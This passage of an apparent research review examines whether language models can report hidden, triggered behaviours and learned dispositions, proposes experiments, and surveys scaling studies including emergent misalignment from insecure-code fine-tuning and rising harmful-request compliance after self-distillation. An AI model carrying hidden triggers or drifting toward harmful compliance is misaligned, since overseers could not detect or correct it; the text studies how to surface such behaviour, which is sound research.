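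The model's failure to say that it has a trigger fits the habit-and-label hypothesis, under which a model describes itself accurately only if training happens to make the right words more likely. Learning when to gamble does not make the sentence "I have a trigger" more likely. Shared inference explains the failure less easily, unless the model worked out the rule but could not express it.

Later work supports both halves of that last possibility. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied seven hidden behaviours in Qwen3-14B, such as answering in French after a trigger. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by taking the average difference between the model's activations on the fine-tuning data for that behaviour and on neutral prompts. They argue that we have no reason to expect this direction to affect the model's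 answers about itself, because a chat model has learned to answer such questions with general claims about being helpful.

They therefore trained an extra LoRA that keeps activations close to the behaviour's direction while the model describes itself. With this LoRA, the model revealed the hidden behaviour in all seven cases, although the training prompts never mentioned any of the behaviours. When they used a random direction instead, the model revealed nothing. So the activations contained information that the model could express, but ordinary fine-tuning had not connected it to self-report.

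Training that only pushed activations towards the behaviour's direction could make the model answer in French when it was supposed to say that it answers in French. The training objective therefore also needed a second direction that separates describing a behaviour from performing it. A single direction can apparently drive both, and which one occurs depends on what else is active. This is compatible with causal bypassing, in which one vector makes a model both take gambles and call itself risky.

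### Whether to call it reasoning

The commenter on *Connecting the Dots* who proposed that fine-tuning links a code name to an existing concept also objected to the word "reasoning". He argued that everything except the link is in place before fine-tuning, and that if building the link counts as reasoning, then so does producing any token.

The researcher who replied did not defend the word. Another commenter in the same discussion found a single learned link unexciting, but worried that once training had created one implicit concept, it could use that concept to build the next, and people would have no list of what the model had learned.

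A broader definition partly answers the objection. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) applies the term when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning doesn't appear in the text the model is processing. The conclusion can be probabilistic or inductive. This definition depends on how hard the conclusion is to reach from the evidence and doesn't require the process to resemble human thinking.

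By that standard, the city result qualifies more easily than the risk result, because a single gamble can nearly reveal the answer in the risk case. The objection to the word is therefore more serious for dispositions, although the commenter raised it about functions.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* nevertheless classifies both results as inductive out-of-context reasoning, which it describes as inferring common patterns from observations in the training data. This description fits the gambles better than the distances, because the distances have nothing visible in common.

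The same study suggests a way to test whether a result involves several steps of reasoning or only association. Its models first learned facts about fictional chatbots, such as that one called Pangolin always answers in German. After seeing German answers in its own conversation, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% before. It may have inferred the behaviour and then looked up the name, or the German text may have activated "Pangolin" because training had linked the two. Huang and colleagues favour a similar associative mechanism as the explanation for both sound and false generalisations.

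One proposed way to separate these is to ask questions for which the nearest association is the wrong answer, such as which chatbot would *not* have given these replies. Another is to ask questions that require a further step, such as whether the model is named after an amphibian. Both kinds of question would apply to the present cases. One could ask a model trained on gambles which of four investors it would least want to hire, and a model trained on distances which city City 50337 is least likely to be. If the second model answers "Paris", it is probably relying mostly on association.

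### A test that separates the hypotheses

The table at the start of this section lacks a case with complementary choice data about an objective that is the model's own and has no name. The condo experiments come close, and removing the characters' names would be a start. But comparing an objective with a fact requires identical evidence for both.

An experiment could use invented objects, such as tiles that differ in their numbers of dots, stripes, corners, holes and colours. Five hidden weights would determine which of two tiles wins. One group of models would train on the question "Which tile do you choose?" and another on "Which tile does the machine keep?", with the same pairs and answers. No example would give a reason for the choice. The machine would have no code name, so the groups would differ only in whether the weights belong to the model or the machine.

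For complementary evidence, the tiles would differ in all five features and most of the choices would be close. For redundant evidence, the preference would depend on one feature, and the tiles in each pair would differ only in that feature, so every choice would reveal the whole preference.

Each version also needs a counterpart with the signs of all its weights reversed. If the weights ω₁ to ω₅ make tile a beat tile b, the reversed weights make b beat a, so a second model can train on the same pairs with every answer swapped. Comparing the two models would cancel out any preference among tiles that they already had, just as comparing Terry's two models cancelled out the changes they shared.

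The hypotheses make different predictions about what the models could then say:

| Hypothesis | The machine's five weights | The model's own single preference | The model's own five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inference | Can state them | Can state it | Can state them equally well |
| Shared vector | Only if existing concepts can express them | Can state it | Only if existing concepts can express them |
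| Habit and label | No prediction | Can state it | Chooses by them but can't state them |

If models could state the machine's weights but not their own, while choosing correctly in both cases, shared inference would be in serious trouble. Equal success would rule out habit and label as the general explanation for self-report. It would not separate shared inference from a shared vector, because one vector can hold a detailed objective. If the model has a direction vₖ for liking each feature, then

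v = ω₁v₁ + ω₂v₂ + ω₃v₃ + ω₄v₄ + ω₅v₅

represents the whole mixture. To separate those two hypotheses, the researchers could replace some features with ones that the model has no ready concept for, such as the remainder when the number of dots is divided by 7. If the shared-vector hypothesis is right, performance should drop sharply even with ample evidence. They could also train a single vector for each group, at the same token, and check whether the same layers work for both.

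A model could state the weights without having adopted the objective, so the test should include a task in a new format. The model might play a game in which it can spend points on tiles, or trade them with another player, without being asked which it prefers. A model that has adopted the objective should collect the tiles that the objective's weights favour, whereas a model that learned about the machine should do so only when playing on the machine's behalf. If the second model also collects them for itself, it has probably attached the weights to tiles in general, and the distinction between knowing a fact about something else and having an objective of its own would be less clear than the table suggests.

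The timing of the tests also matters. Qwen3-32B learned to follow the condo preferences long before it could describe them, so a model that can't state its weights early in training may learn to later. The researchers would have to test both groups repeatedly and compare them at points where their choices are equally accurate.

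## Does the ability grow with model size?

If the same capacity lets a model name a hidden city and describe its own tendency to take risks, the two abilities should improve together as models get larger. No study appears to have measured both at several sizes of one model family. Wang and colleagues measured both, but only in Gemma 3 12B. Other researchers have compared a few sizes on one of the two abilities, or many sizes on something related.

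### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, on the same data for four of their five tasks, leaving out Functions because of the cost. In all four, GPT-4 had the higher average score on questions about the latent. One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses this result, but the main text and the charts both show GPT-4 ahead.

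GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at most of the training tasks themselves. Its error in predicting distances was smaller, about 180 km compared with 280 km, but it did no better at predicting coin flips, the outputs of the two unnamed functions or parity.

For cities, GPT-4 may have given better answers just because it had located the cities more accurately. A better fit can't explain the other three tasks, where GPT-4 fitted the data no better than GPT-3.5 but still answered more questions correctly. It must have been better at turning what it had learned into answers, or have learned the same predictions in a more useful form. In Parity Learning, for example, GPT-3.5 may have relied more on memorised groups of names than GPT-4 did. The unnamed functions are the weakest of the three cases because GPT-3.5 had learned that training task almost perfectly, which left GPT-4 little room to improve.

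On the coin tasks, GPT-4 gained on questions about whether a coin was biased and in which direction, including the one about placing a bet, and it did very well on them. The researchers think part of this gain probably comes from better general reasoning. A model could identify which way a coin is biased and still pick the bet that pays less.

GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating the exact bias. The researchers could tell which coins a model had trained on in 8 of 8 cases for GPT-4 and 22 of 24 for GPT-3.5. If the true rate for GPT-4 were also 22 in 24, they would still get all eight right about half the time, so the perfect score is not evidence of improvement.

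However, the scoring may have hidden a gain, because the models had learned exaggerated biases. When the researchers rescored the written probabilities against these learned biases, GPT-4's score rose but GPT-3.5's did not. They call the result inconclusive, but it suggests that GPT-4 was better at reporting the probability it was using.

### What differed besides size

OpenAI has not published the sizes of the two models or how it trained them, and it may have fine-tuned them differently. Treutlein and colleagues also used three versions of GPT-3.5, depending on the task. They conclude only that the ability may improve with scale.

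The researchers chose their training settings in preliminary experiments on GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-4's lead would probably have been larger with settings chosen for it. But one of the settings was a multiplier on a base learning rate (the size of each training step) that OpenAI chose, and that base rate may have differed between the two models.

The GPT-4 results also average over fewer models: 5 rather than 10 for cities and for parity, 8 rather than 24 for coins, and 10 rather than 20 for the unnamed functions.

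### Llama 3 on parity

The same researchers ran one comparison without most of these problems. They fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, an open model family, on Parity Learning. They did ten runs for each size, and each run used 384,000 training examples, twelve times as many as the GPT models had.

Both sizes beat the baseline, but neither was better overall. The 8B model was better at stating a variable's value when asked directly. The 70B model was better at inserting the value into a piece of text and at choosing which of two words to print.

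So a ninefold increase in size did not make the model better at stating what it had learned. Its gains on the two tests of using that knowledge are hard to interpret, because both were among the four tests with worked examples in the prompt, and a larger model may be better at following such examples. The researchers also used the same learning rate for both sizes, and a rate that suits an 8B model may not suit a 70B one.

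### Floors and ceilings

The results from choice data show no clear growth either. Plunkett and colleagues found that GPT-4o reported its preferences in choices like those between condos about as well as GPT-4o-mini, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 respectively. Given the uncertainty they report for each figure, the true difference could range from about −0.07 to 0.15, so the larger model could have a modest advantage but not a dramatic one. This range doesn't account for variation between training runs, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed these models' sizes either.

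The risk experiments are even less informative about whether the ability grows with model size. Bozoukov and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B described its preference for risk correctly every time, so a larger model could not have scored higher.

This result is evidence about how large a model has to be to do the task at all, but not about whether larger models know their dispositions in more detail. Nine billion parameters are evidently enough to answer "risk" or "safety", and far fewer might be.

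A simple model shows how easily one question can be mistaken for the other. Suppose that ability rises by one unit at each of four sizes, and that the chance of a correct answer is

Φ(ability − difficulty)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. The table compares an easy question (difficulty −2) with a hard one (difficulty 2).

| Model | Ability | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
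| Smallest | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| Second | 1 | 99.9% | 16% |
| Third | 2 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| Largest | 3 | over 99.9% | 84% |

Ability grows at the same rate in both columns. Someone who asked only the easy question would conclude that size makes no difference, while someone who asked only the hard one might conclude that the smallest model lacks the ability and larger models gain it. The risk question is easy in this sense and naming a city is hard, so the apparent contrast between the two abilities could come entirely from the difficulty of the questions.

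The condo correlations don't have this problem, because 0.5 is far from both ends of the scale. They therefore give better evidence than the perfect risk score does that self-report may not improve much with size.

The minimum size also depends on the training data. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots and tested whether the models would then behave like those chatbots. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored about 0% when the training data repeated each description word for word, but well above its untrained score of 2% when as little as a tenth of the data was paraphrases. From the first result alone, one might have concluded that 175 billion parameters were too few.

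When the fine-tuning data included paraphrases, accuracy rose with model size in both GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, averaged over seven chatbots and three training runs. *Out-of-Context Abduction* summarises this and later work as a log-linear trend, in which each doubling of parameters adds about the same amount of accuracy. But these models were fine-tuned on explicit statements of the facts and only had to act on them, not infer them from scattered examples.

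### When larger models infer less

The closest study of model size and hidden structure found the opposite trend. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree of four pairs. Entities on the same branch share properties. The training text states which entity has which property but never describes the tree, so a model can infer it only by combining many sentences.

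The researchers continued the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and mixed these sentences into ordinary text. They also introduced a new property P for just one member of a pair and tested whether the model extended it to the other member, E. To do this, they calculated

log p(P | E) − average of log p(C | E)

where each C is a property that the text gives only to an entity outside the pair. A positive result means that the model favours the property of E's closest relative. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, and with them the evidence for the tree, this preference disappeared.

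The preference weakened as model size increased, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia and from 1 to 7 billion in OLMo 2. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts quickly and so gain less from representing the categories behind them. In support of this, larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and showed less of the preference even in the first 1,000 training steps.

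Another explanation is that the test penalises models for fitting the text well. The text never gives property P to E, so a model that predicted the text perfectly would assign a very low probability to a sentence that did, even if it had inferred the tree. Larger models may have learned both the categories and the absence of this sentence. Asking which entities belong together would be a fairer test. The hidden-city questions don't have this problem, because nothing in the distances makes "Paris" a less likely answer.

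The same study also found that the preference was generally stronger when the researchers introduced the tree later in a model's original pretraining. More pretraining helped even though more parameters didn't. GPT-4 may have differed from GPT-3.5 in both pretraining and size, so its advantage could come from what it had already learned rather than from its size.

Larger models can also do worse because they are harder to train well. In a study of small transformers, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that wider networks were consistently better at combining relations they had learned. But networks of width 64 almost never learned to draw analogies, those of width 128 and 256 learned to more often, and those of width 512 found it harder again. The results for analogies also depended much more on the training settings, so a researcher who used the same settings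 at every width could mistake poor settings for a limit on ability.

### Dispositions in larger models

Other studies measure how strongly models take on a disposition, without asking them to describe it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences on subjects such as power and betrayal, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for how well they reflected human values.

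The gap between the insecure and secure versions had a correlation of 0.67 with model size. The gap was 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and close to zero for the smallest models. Among the open models, only the two chat-trained models above 200 billion parameters showed a significant gap in both training runs.

The trend depends heavily on those very large models. They are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters, and counting only the active ones could change the correlation considerably.

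When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly worse on the same sentences, so 200 billion parameters is not a general threshold. The correlation with size was even higher, at 0.90. Medical advice is closer to the test questions about harm, so a smaller model may not need to generalise as far.

The evidence within single model families is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 42% of answers misaligned in Qwen3 32B but at most 9% in Qwen3 8B. They also cite Dickson and colleagues, who found that misalignment decreased slightly with model size between 1 and 32 billion parameters, but the trend was not statistically significant.

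*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a clearer trend. It covers six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each trained repeatedly on its own outputs. The larger the model, the more its compliance with harmful requests increased. The 32B model's score rose by about 65 points on two benchmarks, while the 0.6B model's score fell. This may be partly because the smaller models were more compliant to begin with, so their scores had less room to rise.

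These studies suggest that the same fine-tuning can change a larger model's behaviour more. But their training data doesn't include choices from which a model must infer a set of preferences, and a model whose behaviour changes more won't necessarily describe the change better.

### A scaling experiment

The missing experiment would test several sizes of one model family on both kinds of latent. The tile choices proposed earlier would suit it, because one group of models learns a machine's preferences and another group learns preferences of its own, both from the same pairs and answers.

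The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same text in the same order, so they differ little except in size, but the smaller ones may be too weak to answer questions about what they have learned. Qwen3 models are better at answering questions, but a developer may train small and large chat models differently, for example by training the small ones on the large ones' outputs. Running the experiment on both families would show whether a trend depends on either problem.

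Researchers should choose a learning rate separately for each model size and save the models at many points during training. They could then compare sizes at the same loss on new pairs of tiles instead of at the same number of steps. Two models at the same step can be at very different stages of learning. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 steps, before its other answers became significantly worse. Because larger models may reach a given loss with fewer examples, researchers should also report the results for equal amounts of data.

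A control for general ability would be just as important. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers could put the five weights in each model's prompt and ask the same questions. If a small model still answers badly, it has trouble with the questions themselves, so its failure after fine-tuning would be weak evidence that it hadn't inferred the weights.

Comparing model sizes requires repeated runs at each size, with different hidden weights. Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs of Llama 3.1 70B produced gaps of 0.99 and 2.06 points, and only the second was significant. Suppose scores in the tile experiment have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across runs. With three runs per size, the difference between two sizes would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. Ten runs per size would reduce the standard error to about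 4.5 points.

To compare growth in the two abilities, the researchers could fit

Φ⁻¹(score) = a + b log₂N + K(c + d log₂N)

where N is the number of parameters, and K is 0 for the machine's preferences and 1 for the model's own. The slope b says how quickly the ability to state the machine's preferences grows with each doubling in size, and d says how much faster or slower the other ability grows. Using Φ⁻¹ corrects for the compression near 0% and 100% in the table above, but it can't recover a trend from scores that are all perfect. The questions would have to be hard enough for even the largest model to make mistakes.

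A value of d near zero would only weakly support a single capacity, since many unrelated abilities improve with size. A clear difference would be more informative. If larger models became better at stating the machine's weights but not the other set, while choosing equally well by both, that would count against shared inference.
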